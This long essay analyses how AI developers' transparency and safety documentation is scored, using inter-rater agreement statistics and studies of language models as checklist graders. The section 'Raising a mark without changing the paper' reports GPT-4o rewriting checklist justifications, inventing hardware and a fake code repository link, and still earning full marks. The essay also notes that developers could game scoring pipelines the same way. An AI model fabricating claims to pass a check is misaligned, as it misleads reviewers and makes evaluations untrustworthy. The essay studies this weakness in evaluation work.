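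Many researchers have nevertheless used STROBE to judge study quality. In *Uses and misuses of the STROBE statement* (2011), da Costa, Cevallos and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 of the 640 articles they found that cited STROBE. Of the 32 observational studies in the sample, 26 had used the checklist as intended, to guide their own reporting. Of the 19 systematic reviews, ten had used it to judge how well other researchers had carried out their studies. With so few reviews, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

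One review of dengue research scored studies as percentages on an adapted version of STROBE and excluded every study below 50%. The first item on the STROBE list is whether the title or abstract names the study's design. A sound study loses credit if its title is uninformative, although, as da Costa and colleagues point out, the wording of a title cannot affect a study's findings. *Failure of a numerical quality assessment scale to identify potential risk* describes the opposite error, in which a biased but well-reported study gets a high score because the scale includes items on reporting.

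Lack of training does not seem to explain the misuse, since half of the ten reviews had an author in an epidemiology or public health department. Da Costa and colleagues suspect that reviewers turned to STROBE because they had no accepted tool for judging the conduct of observational studies. People who want to compare AI developers' safety work have a similar problem, because they can read model reports but can seldom inspect the work.

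Da Costa and colleagues did not object to reviewers who used STROBE only to assess reporting. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, think even this is a mistake without a proper scoring tool. A guideline lists the minimum that a paper should contain, so a paper that covers 80% of it is incomplete. But almost no published paper covers everything, so researchers invent their own pass marks. One team may call a paper well reported at 70%, another only at 80%. Some teams mark items yes or no, others allow partial marks, and a few use a five-point scale.

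A score also depends on how the scorer treats items that do not apply to the paper. Suppose a checklist has 25 items, five of which are irrelevant to a particular paper, and the paper satisfies 15 of the other 20. Its score is 75% if the scorer leaves out the five, 60% if they count as failures and 80% if they count as passes. Deciding which items are irrelevant takes judgement, so two scorers may disagree on that too.

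Logullo and colleagues treat TRIPOD as the exception. It is a guideline for studies of statistical models that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis, and its developers published a separate scoring form. (Gary Collins, a co-author of the critique, was involved in TRIPOD.) One guideline item calls for a description of where the data came from, both for developing the model and for testing it. The form splits this item into two yes/no questions, and a study that both developed and tested a model gets the point only if both answers are yes. Under the form's instructions, a reference to another article is not enough.

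Much of this criticism does not apply to instruments such as the Transparency Index and STREAM, whose designers intended them for scoring from the start and specified what earns each mark. The AI Accountability Lab did for the EU's template roughly what the TRIPOD team did for its guideline. Logullo and colleagues also want designers to test a scoring tool before anyone relies on it, by checking that it covers the whole concept, that it agrees with any established measure and that different scorers get the same result. The AI instruments have undergone little of this testing.

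### The case for a total

Stanford CRFM acknowledged most of these objections when it launched the Transparency Index. It said that indexes can be reductive and too subjective, that someone has to choose the items and weights, and that companies may game them. But it argued that an index turns a vague concept into a definite number, which helps the public follow the subject and gives officials something to act on. It compared indexes to the benchmarks AI researchers already use to measure progress.

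Wan and colleagues report that the first edition received press coverage and contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. They are describing their own project, and nobody knows what the same findings would have achieved without a ranking. Still, it is reasonable to argue that a total score attracts attention, and that argument only requires the total to count the items a company satisfied.

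Publishing the score for each item reduces the drawbacks of a total. After critics objected to the equal weights in a study of medical abstracts, Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, agreed that the weights could be unfair and that nobody had validated the checklist for scoring. She defended giving the total alongside the result for each item, so that readers can see which items authors neglect. Stanford CRFM likewise publishes every item score with the reason for it, so a reader who cares only about risks can ignore the total and add up the risk items.

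The other argument for a total is that it allows scores to be tracked over time. Wan and colleagues say that the value of an index depends on repeating it, and they describe the 2025 scores as a return to the 2023 level. In a formative index, though, changing the items changes the concept being measured. The difference between the 2024 and 2025 totals therefore reflects changes in both what companies did and what counted as "transparency".

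Exam boards have a similar problem because they set new questions every year. They repeat a few old questions and adjust the marks according to how the new candidates do on them. This works because the repeated questions measure the same ability as the rest of the exam. The nine items that the Transparency Index kept can show whether companies have become more open about those matters, but they cannot represent the rest of the list.

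## How far human scorers agree

Two people using the same checklist can score the same document differently. To measure how often this happens, researchers have two people score the same documents separately and compare their scores before any discussion.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two scorers gave the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the scorers are only guessing. If two people each mark nine in ten items as met, choosing them at random, they will on average agree that 81% of items are met and 1% are not, for a total agreement of 82%.

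Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the scorers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of two scorers who agree on 90 of 100 items but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Their kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

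When both scorers mark a share p of yes/no items as met, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². The same raw agreement can therefore give very different kappas, depending on p. The figures below are calculated for raw agreement of 89.4%, the rate on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

| Share of items marked as met | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.79 |
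| 30% | 58% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.41 |

This prevalence effect is common. In *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in otolaryngology*, two reviewers scored trials of ear, nose and throat treatments against the CONSORT guideline. Their raw agreement was 87%, but their kappa was only 0.32. By calculation, a gap that wide arises when each reviewer gives one mark, such as "reported", to about 89% of the items.

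Kappa is undefined when both scorers give every document the same mark, because the formula divides zero by zero. In 2025, all 13 companies in the Transparency Index earned the points for publishing a change log and terms of use. If both scorers marked these items as met every time, kappa cannot measure how reliable the items are.

Some researchers therefore also report an adjusted kappa that ignores how common each mark was, which for yes/no items is 2pₒ − 1. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* gives both versions for each item of CONSORT-AI, the CONSORT extension for trials of AI systems, along with an overall ordinary kappa of 0.81. Publishing both is sensible because when hardly any document satisfies an item, a low kappa may reflect that rarity more than careless scoring.

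For totals and grades, researchers often use the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between documents / (variance between documents + variance due to scorers and error)

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and the intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.269. So about 27% of the variance in the ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. Researchers commonly call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.9 excellent, as *Quality of Reporting in Preclinical Urethral Tissue Engineering Studies* does.

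An ordinary correlation is a less demanding test than an intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement. If one scorer gives every document exactly ten points more than another, their totals correlate perfectly, but the intraclass correlation counts the ten-point difference as error.

Stanford CRFM called its 2023 kappa "substantial", a label from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that this scale was made for behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. For a similar chance-corrected statistic, it proposes minimums of 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment or regulatory compliance. These thresholds are also a matter of judgement. Calculating how much the disagreements could change a company's total is more informative than applying either the labels or the thresholds.

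### Agreement figures for AI scores

The Transparency Index has reported raw agreement in every edition. The second figure, in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), was almost the same as the first.

| Edition | Marks compared | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa | Disagreements per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 (published) | 14.8 |
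| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | About 0.70 (calculated) | 14.7 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | About 0.75 (calculated) | 10.6 |

The two calculated kappas depend on the share of items the scorers marked as met before companies replied. For 2024, kappa is about 0.70 for any share between 40% and 60%. For 2025, the final mean score was 41 and companies' replies had added almost ten points, so the scorers must have initially marked about 31% of items as met.

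Wan and colleagues note that 89.4% is the highest agreement rate of any edition. Part of the rise probably comes from lower scores rather than better scoring. If kappa had stayed at 0.70 while the share of items met fell from about half to 31%, raw agreement would still have risen from 85.3% to about 87%. Stricter wording may explain the other two points or so. For example, earlier editions had no clear standard for whether outsiders could reproduce an evaluation. The 2025 items require published code and prompts, and two scorers should rarely disagree about whether code is online.

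Stanford CRFM reported that scorers disagreed in 2023 mainly because one had overlooked relevant information or the two had interpreted the fine detail of an item differently. More careful reading can fix oversights, but differences in interpretation will recur with new scorers unless the team rewrites the item.

Other AI scores come with less evidence about scorer agreement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them separately judged most of the tests, and then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote where they could not reach consensus. For lack of time, only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report. The paper reports the final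 marks but no agreement rate, even though one STREAM criterion is that developers state how well their own human graders agreed.

SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks can't be used to calculate an agreement rate because no two researchers scored the same item independently. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that one researcher made the initial judgements in three of the four areas and another did so in the fourth. Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. A reviewer who sees a first score of 50% may accept it even if they would have given 25% on their own. The Future of Life Institute could calculate an intraclass correlation for its AI Safety Index from its seven sets of grades, but it keeps those grades confidential.

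Graded marks also make agreement harder to summarise. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating to only 60% of the controls, but their ratings were within one level for 29 of the 30. Weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement. It was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, which penalise small differences less. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa for a checklist with partial credit should therefore name the weights.

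### What disagreements do to a total

On the Transparency Index, each disagreement between two scorers changes the difference between their totals by one point in either direction, and many of these changes cancel out. The figures that follow are calculated from the published number of disagreements in 2025.

If the 10.6 disagreements per company are independent and each is equally likely to favour either scorer, the difference between the two totals has a variance of 10.6 and a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The two totals would then be within 6.4 points of each other about 95% of the time.

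Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some people are more lenient than others. If the same scorer gave the higher score in 80% of the disagreements, that person's totals would be about 6.4 points higher on average. This would have little effect on the ranking if the same two people scored every company, since all the totals would shift by roughly the same amount. If different people scored different companies, the ranking would partly depend on which companies got the more lenient scorers.

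The 2025 totals range from 14 to 95, a spread about 25 times the standard deviation, so scorer error cannot explain why IBM finished ahead of xAI. The scores of the seven companies in the middle are much closer together. AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35, DeepSeek at 32 and Meta at 31. The seventh company, Alibaba, scored 26.

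If one person scores one company, someone else scores another, and their errors are independent, the gap between the two totals also has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Scorer error is therefore an unlikely explanation only for gaps larger than about 6.4 points. None of the gaps between neighbours in the middle group is that large. Of the 21 pairs among the seven companies, 12 are far enough apart.

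If DeepSeek's true lead over Meta is one point, a new pair of scorers would put Meta ahead nearly two times in five. With a true lead of five points, like Anthropic's over Google, a new pair would reverse the order about one time in sixteen.

The published marks come from two people, which should make them more accurate than one person's. If discussion works about as well as averaging two independent scores, the gap needed to separate two companies falls to about 4.5 points. Anthropic would then be clearly ahead of Google, and Meta clearly ahead of Alibaba, but the order of neighbouring companies between Google and Meta would still be doubtful.

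The data therefore support sorting companies into groups better than ranking them exactly. IBM is first by 23 points, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). AI21 Labs is 20 points ahead of Anthropic, the highest of the middle seven. The lowest of the seven is eight points ahead of Mistral (18), which is followed by Midjourney and xAI. Within the middle group, Anthropic is far enough ahead of OpenAI to conclude that it disclosed more, but Amazon's four-point lead over OpenAI is too small to support the same conclusion with confidence.

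A single reliability coefficient would not show this difference. Under the same assumptions, the intraclass correlation for one scorer's totals is about 0.99 across all 13 companies, because the companies differ so much. Among the middle seven it is about 0.9, which many researchers would still call good or excellent, even though one scorer per company is not enough to rank any two neighbouring companies reliably.

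These calculations cover only disagreement over marks. Companies gained almost ten points on average by replying to their draft scores, about three times the standard deviation between scorers.

### Consensus meetings and separate teams

The final Transparency Index scores contain no disagreements because the two scorers discussed and resolved each one. Discussion can correct oversights, such as when one scorer missed the paragraph on energy use and the other points to it. But if the scorers interpret an item differently, they still settle on one score, which doesn't show that anyone else would have chosen it. The more senior or more stubborn scorer may have prevailed. Because agreement after discussion is always 100%, only the agreement rate beforehand is evidence of reliability.

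To test the marks a pair of scorers agrees on, a second pair would have to score the same companies, hold its own meeting and compare its results with the first pair's. Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in medicine without commissioning new scoring. For *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, they collected 903 systematic reviews that had used the same tool, looked for studies that more than one review had appraised, and compared the reviews' final ratings. If two groups separately applied STREAM to the same model report, their final scores could be compared in the same way.

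Two members of one team will probably agree more often than two strangers. They may have written the items together, and they share unwritten rules about borderline cases. On the Transparency Index, they also work from the same compiled information. If a company published its water use on a page that nobody found, both scorers will mark the item as unmet and count as agreeing. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future editions might use scorers from outside the research team, but the 2025 scorers were again team members. *The Evidence Project risk of bias tool* also warns that its own agreement figures may be higher because both reviewers came from one study team.

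Medical research shows how much ratings can differ between teams. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, has a tool for judging whether flaws in a trial could have biased its results. Reviewers rate each aspect of the trial as low, high or unclear risk. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, by Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, compared Cochrane reviewers' existing ratings of 108 physical therapy trials with those of an outside panel. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.02, hardly better than chance. For individual parts of the tool, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.62, with a median of 0.19.

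Much of the disagreement was about whether to rate doubtful trials as high risk or unclear. Cochrane reviewers rated 66 trials as high risk and 33 as unclear, while the outside panel rated 31 as high risk and 74 as unclear. The Cochrane reviewers gave a high-risk rating to 45 trials that the panel rated as unclear. Two teams grading AI developers' safety practices could disagree in the same way about a point that a model report leaves out.

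Other comparisons between teams have found higher agreement. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared the ratings that different reviews had given to the same trials, with up to 74 trials per item. Item kappas ranged from −0.04, for whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, to 0.82, for whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment. The summary score had an intraclass correlation of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.81). A sum can be more reliable than many of its items because some of the errors cancel out, as they do in the Transparency Index.

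Scorers using the Cochrane tool have to judge how well researchers ran a trial, which is harder than checking whether a fact appears in a document. So separate teams would probably agree more often on the Transparency Index than they did on the Cochrane tool. Agreement between two teams might be only slightly lower than agreement within one, but the index's own figures don't show the size of the difference.

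Clear rules and training may narrow the difference. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* compared ratings of 56 trials by four inexperienced raters, randomly assigned to minimal or intensive training on the Cochrane tool, with those of two experienced raters. Across the items, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training. With two people in each group, the better pair may have been better at the task regardless of training. But in the study's protocol, the team credited training and decision rules written in advance for the unusually high agreement in its earlier work.

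*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) had two outside coders judge 11 AI benchmarks on eight dimensions. They used a fixed rubric and had to quote evidence. They agreed on 81 of 88 marks, for a kappa of 0.85. On five more benchmarks, they disagreed on only one of 40 marks. So scorers who did not design a rubric can agree closely when the rubric specifies what to look for.

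### Items that divide scorers

Scorers can agree well overall but no better than chance on individual items. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* used a 108-question version of ARRIVE, the guideline for reporting animal studies. Forty-two people scored 672 manuscripts between them, and the study compared two reviewers' marks for each. The reviewers agreed on at least four-fifths of the questions for 72% of manuscripts. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.90 for whether the title names the species to −0.03 for whether the authors "explicitly specified" the unit of analysis (such as animals, cages or litters) for at least one test.

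*A Systematic Evaluation of the Impact of STRICTA and CONSORT Recommendations* found a similar spread in reports of acupuncture trials. Assessors of 19 papers reached an overall kappa of 0.84 on eight CONSORT items and 0.78 on the 31 items of STRICTA, the reporting guideline for acupuncture. Kappa was at least 0.8 on 17 of the STRICTA items but below 0.4 on six, including those on the style of acupuncture and the patient's response to the needle.

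A scorer can check whether a title names a species by finding the name, but judging whether something is "explicit", "clear", "adequate" or "sufficient" also means deciding how much is enough. Many AI checklist items require this kind of judgment. Scorers using the 2025 Transparency Index must judge whether the training data is described "in enough detail to be externally replicable" and whether there is a "clear description" of the model's learning objectives. Scorers using STREAM must judge whether a report describes "in sufficient detail" how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and they award full credit when the report includes "all or most" of the listed elements.

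Reed and colleagues concede that "reasonable observers could disagree" with some of their STREAM marks, even when using the same rubric. The same difficulty arises at every step of SaferAI's scale, where a company gets 50% on a criterion for "decent information" and 75% for "substantial detail". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between levels aren't always sharp, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind each mark so that readers can disagree with them.

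Scorers also disagree when documentation describes a practice without proving it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* reports that assessors disagreed mostly where documentation described a security measure but they had no separate file or setting to inspect. For example, a project might say that it scans its code for vulnerabilities without showing that a failed scan would block a release. One assessor could give credit for the description while the other withheld it for lack of proof. The assessors settled ambiguous cases by choosing the lower mark. Model reports contain many similar statements about safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect.

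Agreement can be even lower when people rate documentation for overall quality. For *MetaGAI* (2026), two annotators rated model cards and data cards (the equivalent for datasets) from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. Despite detailed rubrics and practice examples, their ratings correlated at only 0.44, so one annotator's ratings accounted for about a fifth of the variance in the other's.

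Vague wording does not explain every low kappa. The weak STRICTA items include the number of treatment sessions, which sounds factual. The prevalence effect can also make an item look worse than it is. Suppose two scorers each find that 5% of papers specify the unit of analysis, but with no papers in common. They agree on 90% of the papers, yet kappa is about −0.05. None of these studies directly tested the effect of vague wording by giving scorers two versions of the same item.

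Not all checklists show such uneven results. In *Quality of Reporting of Randomized Clinical Trials in Tai Chi Interventions*, kappa was at least 0.8 on 95% of 40 CONSORT items, but the second rater reviewed only ten articles. If about half of the articles satisfy an item, one disagreement lowers kappa from 1 to 0.8. If one rater marks the item as met in all ten articles and the other in nine, kappa is 0. Ten documents are enough to reveal a badly confusing item but not to rank the others by reliability.

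Checklist designers can often replace a vague adjective with the facts they want. An item could ask whether a report gives the prompt, the tools available to the model and the number of attempts per question, instead of whether it describes the test conditions in sufficient detail. Two scorers would then agree more often. But a developer could list all three and leave out something else that strongly affected the result, such as the model's time limit per question. Both scorers would still award the point, though a specialist applying the vaguer item might have withheld it.

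## Scoring by language models

Scoring model reports by hand takes a long time, so some researchers use language models instead. In a typical pipeline, a program retrieves passages about each checklist item, one or more language models label the item from those passages, and a majority vote settles any differences. The program then adds up the results.

The AI Transparency Atlas used three language models for the labelling and scored 50 models for under three dollars. Mamirov and colleagues say they validated the pipeline, meaning that it ran on many kinds of models and documents. They report no comparison with human scores, so its error rate is unknown.

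It is also unclear how much a vague disclosure earns. The paper gives superficial information a lower score than detailed information, but the project's website, AI Transparency Atlas, describes an all-or-nothing rule. On the website's first page of results, all eight models get 100% for risk mitigations. All eight developers may describe their safeguards well, or a passing mention may be enough for full marks.

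Under the all-or-nothing rule, the website's figures imply that xAI's Grok 3 got full marks for describing its training dataset. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave the same model at most 3 of 34 points for disclosing what went into building it. Both scores could be defensible because the index requires more detail, but a person would have to read xAI's documents to check whether they are.

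### What an AI agent found and missed

Wan and colleagues tested the retrieval step on the six companies that did not write their own reports for the 2025 Transparency Index. While team members searched for information on each company, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources. Team members then noted, for each item, whether the two searches had found much the same information or one had found more.

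For each company, the agent missed information that people had found on 4 to 16 of the 100 items, or 8 on average. It found more than people did on 8 to 17 items, or 13 on average. The items where it found more outnumbered the items where it missed information for five companies, and for Alibaba there were 16 of each.

The agent was best at finding information about what happens after a model's release, where it added material on 3 to 14 items per company. On what went into the model, it added material on at most one item and missed material on up to eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about training are usually in a few documents that need close reading, while facts about a model's use are scattered across many pages. The Atlas works from chunks of search results, so it may also be weak at finding information about training.

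People mostly erred by overlooking things. The agent did that too, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant, and team members often needed deep knowledge of the subject to reject them. In a fully automated pipeline, such a passage would go straight to the labelling models and could earn a point.

This test covered finding information, not scoring, which two people still did for every item. Extra information about an item does not always change its mark. The judges also came from the team whose search they were comparing with the agent's. Even so, the result shows a weakness in human scoring. Without the agent, both scorers would have worked from files that lacked relevant material on about 13 items per company, more than the 10.6 items on which they disagreed.

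### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

If three language models each mislabel 20% of yes/no items and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10% of items. If they all make the same errors, the vote is wrong on 20%, even though the models always agree.

Errors are likely to overlap in a pipeline like the Atlas because all three models read the same retrieved text. If the search misses the page on which a developer describes its child safety tests, all three models will label that subsection Absent, even if each scores the retrieved text correctly.

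Models can also read a text the same way as each other but differently from people. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for 17 rheumatology articles against STROBE, the guideline for observational studies. The scores came from ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, five human reviewers and the articles' own authors, who had already filled in their checklists. Overall agreement among the models, reviewers and authors was 85%, and both models matched every person on simple items such as the study's background and objectives.

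However, the two models agreed with each other fairly well on how the articles handled missing data (0.67 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa) but had low agreement with the junior reviewers. The models' agreement with each other was 0.56 on how the articles grouped continuous measurements into categories. People largely agreed among themselves on that item, but their agreement with the models was 0.4 or lower. A majority vote would not have corrected a misreading the models shared.

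Some of the difference may come from the instructions. Bilgin and colleagues told the models not to infer missing details, whereas an experienced reviewer can often work out from a table or flowchart what happened to patients who dropped out. On the item about dropouts, Gemini and the senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict. The study had no correct answer to compare them with, so it cannot show which was right.

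Models from different companies can also disagree widely. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three models the same prompt and the same 20 randomised trials. The average score was 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Weighted kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Five trials passed a 90% threshold on ChatGPT's scores, but none did on either of the other models' scores. The study had no human scores, so it could not establish which model was most accurate. Even so, a developer's total could depend on which model the scorer used.

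### Comparisons with human labels

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the gaps in a document. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 150 trials. Two trained people labelled each of CONSORT's 37 items as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models, gave the right label 80.6% of the time, but a program that labelled every item "compliant" would have been right 69.7% of the time.

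The best kappa was only 0.28. Pooling all the marks would give a kappa of at least 0.36 at 80.6% accuracy, so the published figure may be an average over items or articles. Models recognised reported information well but were poor at noticing omissions. The best model scored 0.385 for detecting omissions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of omissions a model catches with the share of items it flags as omitted that really are.

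The models also confused related facts. Many cited a trial's method of generating a random sequence as evidence for a separate item, that staff could not foresee the next patient's treatment. A model scoring AI documentation could similarly take the name of a test as evidence of how the developer graded it.

Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, found the same leniency in some models but not in others. They first tested ten models on ten systematic reviews. Giving the models the PRISMA checklist along with the review raised average accuracy from 45% to about 79%, with individual models ranging from 70.6% to 82.8%. The checklist's file format made no real difference.

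They then ran one of the more lenient models, Qwen3-Max, on 120 reviews. It recognised 95.1% of the items that people had marked as reported (its sensitivity) but only 49.3% of those they had marked as missing (its specificity). It detected no omissions at all on 14 items. For example, people found that 92 reviews did not report how the reviewers had tabulated or displayed their results, and Qwen3-Max passed all 92. It was too strict on a few other items. For example, it failed 55 of the 91 reviews that reported whether their data were available.

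GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 85.7% on the first ten reviews. The difference between the two models matters a great deal for a total. If a document truly satisfies a share p of the items, its expected score is

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The table applies this formula to three totals from the 2025 Transparency Index, assuming that the human scores are correct and that the models would make errors at the same rates as on PRISMA.

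| Human total | Expected total from Qwen3-Max | Expected total from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (xAI) | 57 | 23 |
| 41 (the mean) | 69 | 40 |
| 95 (IBM) | 93 | 74 |

Scoring with Qwen3-Max would shrink the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring companies from 81 points to 36, mainly because the least open companies would gain the most. Scoring with GPT-5 would give a nearly correct mean, but only because its two kinds of error cancel out when averaged, and IBM's score would still fall by 21 points.

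A model's bias on one checklist does not predict its bias on another. In *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025) compared four free chatbots' scores for 20 systematic reviews with published human scores. The human average on PRISMA was 61%, while the chatbots' averages ranged from 84% to 91%. On 20 overviews of reviews, scored against a similar guideline called PRIOR, the same chatbots scored only 6 to 14 points higher than the humans. Different teams produced the two sets of human scores, so differences in their strictness may explain some of the change.

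Other comparisons have found that language models score too high. The review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes a study in which language models scored clinical guidelines about 25% higher than people did on a reporting checklist. The review attributes the difference to "sensitivity to form over substance".

In the most favourable large study, a model erred in the other direction. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, tested several models on 50 trials that people had already labelled against CONSORT. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini 81%. The published figures give a kappa of about 0.6 for both. When GPT-4o-mini marked an item as met, it was right 97% of the time, but it missed 23% of the items that were met. Laï-king and Paroubek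 (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, found a similar accuracy, 85%, on trial abstracts, which are much shorter.

Srinivasan and colleagues then scored 21,041 trials with GPT-4o-mini. Four reviewers checked its decisions on 70 of these articles and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. The reviewers could see the model's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The model gave identical results in three runs on the 50 labelled trials, so its scoring was consistent there, though not necessarily accurate.

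### Items about events that may not have happened

Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four CONSORT items because the model marked them as unmet where human reviewers considered them not applicable. These items cover changes to a trial's methods, changes to its outcomes, interim analyses (looking at the results before the trial ends) and the reasons for ending the trial. Many trials never change their methods, for example, so their reports don't mention any changes.

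A study by He and colleagues also found a problem with three of the same items, but there the models called the items not applicable and the human experts called them non-compliant. A model could therefore give the same answer in both studies and be marked right in one and wrong in the other. Some of the model error counted in these studies is disagreement between people about how to score an item that a report doesn't mention. The item on why a trial ended also divided the three models most in Tsybulnik and colleagues' study, which counted items that did not apply as failures.

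AI checklists contain similar items. A developer that reports no misuse incidents may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. Checklist designers can remove some of this ambiguity by requiring developers to state explicitly when there were no incidents. Srinivasan and colleagues instead propose asking the scoring model two questions, first whether the event occurred and then whether the authors reported it properly. This works only if the document shows whether the event occurred.

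Most of these studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may miss fewer omissions. None of the studies scored documentation of AI models. The Transparency Index's 1,300 published marks for 2025, each with a written reason, could provide human labels for testing a pipeline like the Atlas. The testers would have to stop the search tool from finding the published marks, and report errors separately for disclosed and undisclosed items.

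### Raising a mark without changing the paper

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, requires authors to submit a 15-question checklist with each paper. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on GPT-4 that authors could use in 2024. The assistant compared their checklist answers with their papers and suggested improvements, and reviewers never saw its output.

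Authors submitted 234 papers, some more than once. The assistant recommended improvements on 8 to 13 of the 15 questions for every paper. Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. Authors who had a bad experience may have been less likely to answer, although respondents' initial expectations were similar to everyone else's.

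In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice. When they changed a justification, they at least doubled its length more than half the time. The assistant's verdict improved on 13% of the questions where authors had rewritten a justification, compared with 7% of those where they had changed nothing on the checklist. Some authors had probably improved the paper as well, so these figures do not show that longer justifications alone improved the verdicts.

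Goldberg and colleagues tested that separately. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications using the assistant's feedback, without changing the paper. After three rounds, average scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o had described hardware that the paper never mentioned and made up a link to a code repository, and the assistant gave both full marks.

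The attack used justifications written for the checker, which would not be part of the input to a pipeline that scores only public documents. But a developer could exploit a public scoring pipeline similarly, by testing drafts of a model report and rewording them until the labels improved. Mamirov and colleagues argue that requiring detail and using three models makes the Atlas harder to game. They have not tested this against a developer who rewrites text in response to its scores, which the Atlas dashboard shows for each subsection.

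Even an assistant that resisted such rewriting could check only a paper's claims. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes this objection to the NeurIPS assistant, which could check whether a paper claimed to report error bars (margins of uncertainty around a result) but not whether anyone had run the experiment.

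## How partial credit and weights change a total

Two scorers who agree on every fact in a model report can still give it different totals. They may disagree about how much credit to give a half-answered item, what to do with an item that doesn't apply, or how much weight each item gets. Keeping the findings fixed and changing only the scoring rule shows how much each choice affects the total.

### Half marks in STREAM

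In STREAM's rubric, McCaslin and colleagues break each criterion into short elements. A report earns half a point if it includes every minimum element, and the full point if it also includes "all or most" of the further elements. If it omits any of the minimum elements, it earns nothing, however many further elements it includes.

One criterion covers how the testers drew out the model's abilities. If they did no extra training for the test, the minimum has four elements: how they prompted the model, how they sampled its answers (for example, by taking the best of five), whether it had tools, and whether it had scaffolding, which is software that helps a model work through a task in steps. The six further elements are how the testers designed the prompts, example prompts, a list of the tools, a description of the scaffolding, the limits on time or length, and settings such as how much randomness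 they allowed. Three imaginary reports might do as follows:

| Report | Minimum elements (of 4) | Further elements (of 6) | STREAM mark | Share of all elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 0.5 or 1 | 70% |
| R | 3 | 6 | 0 | 90% |

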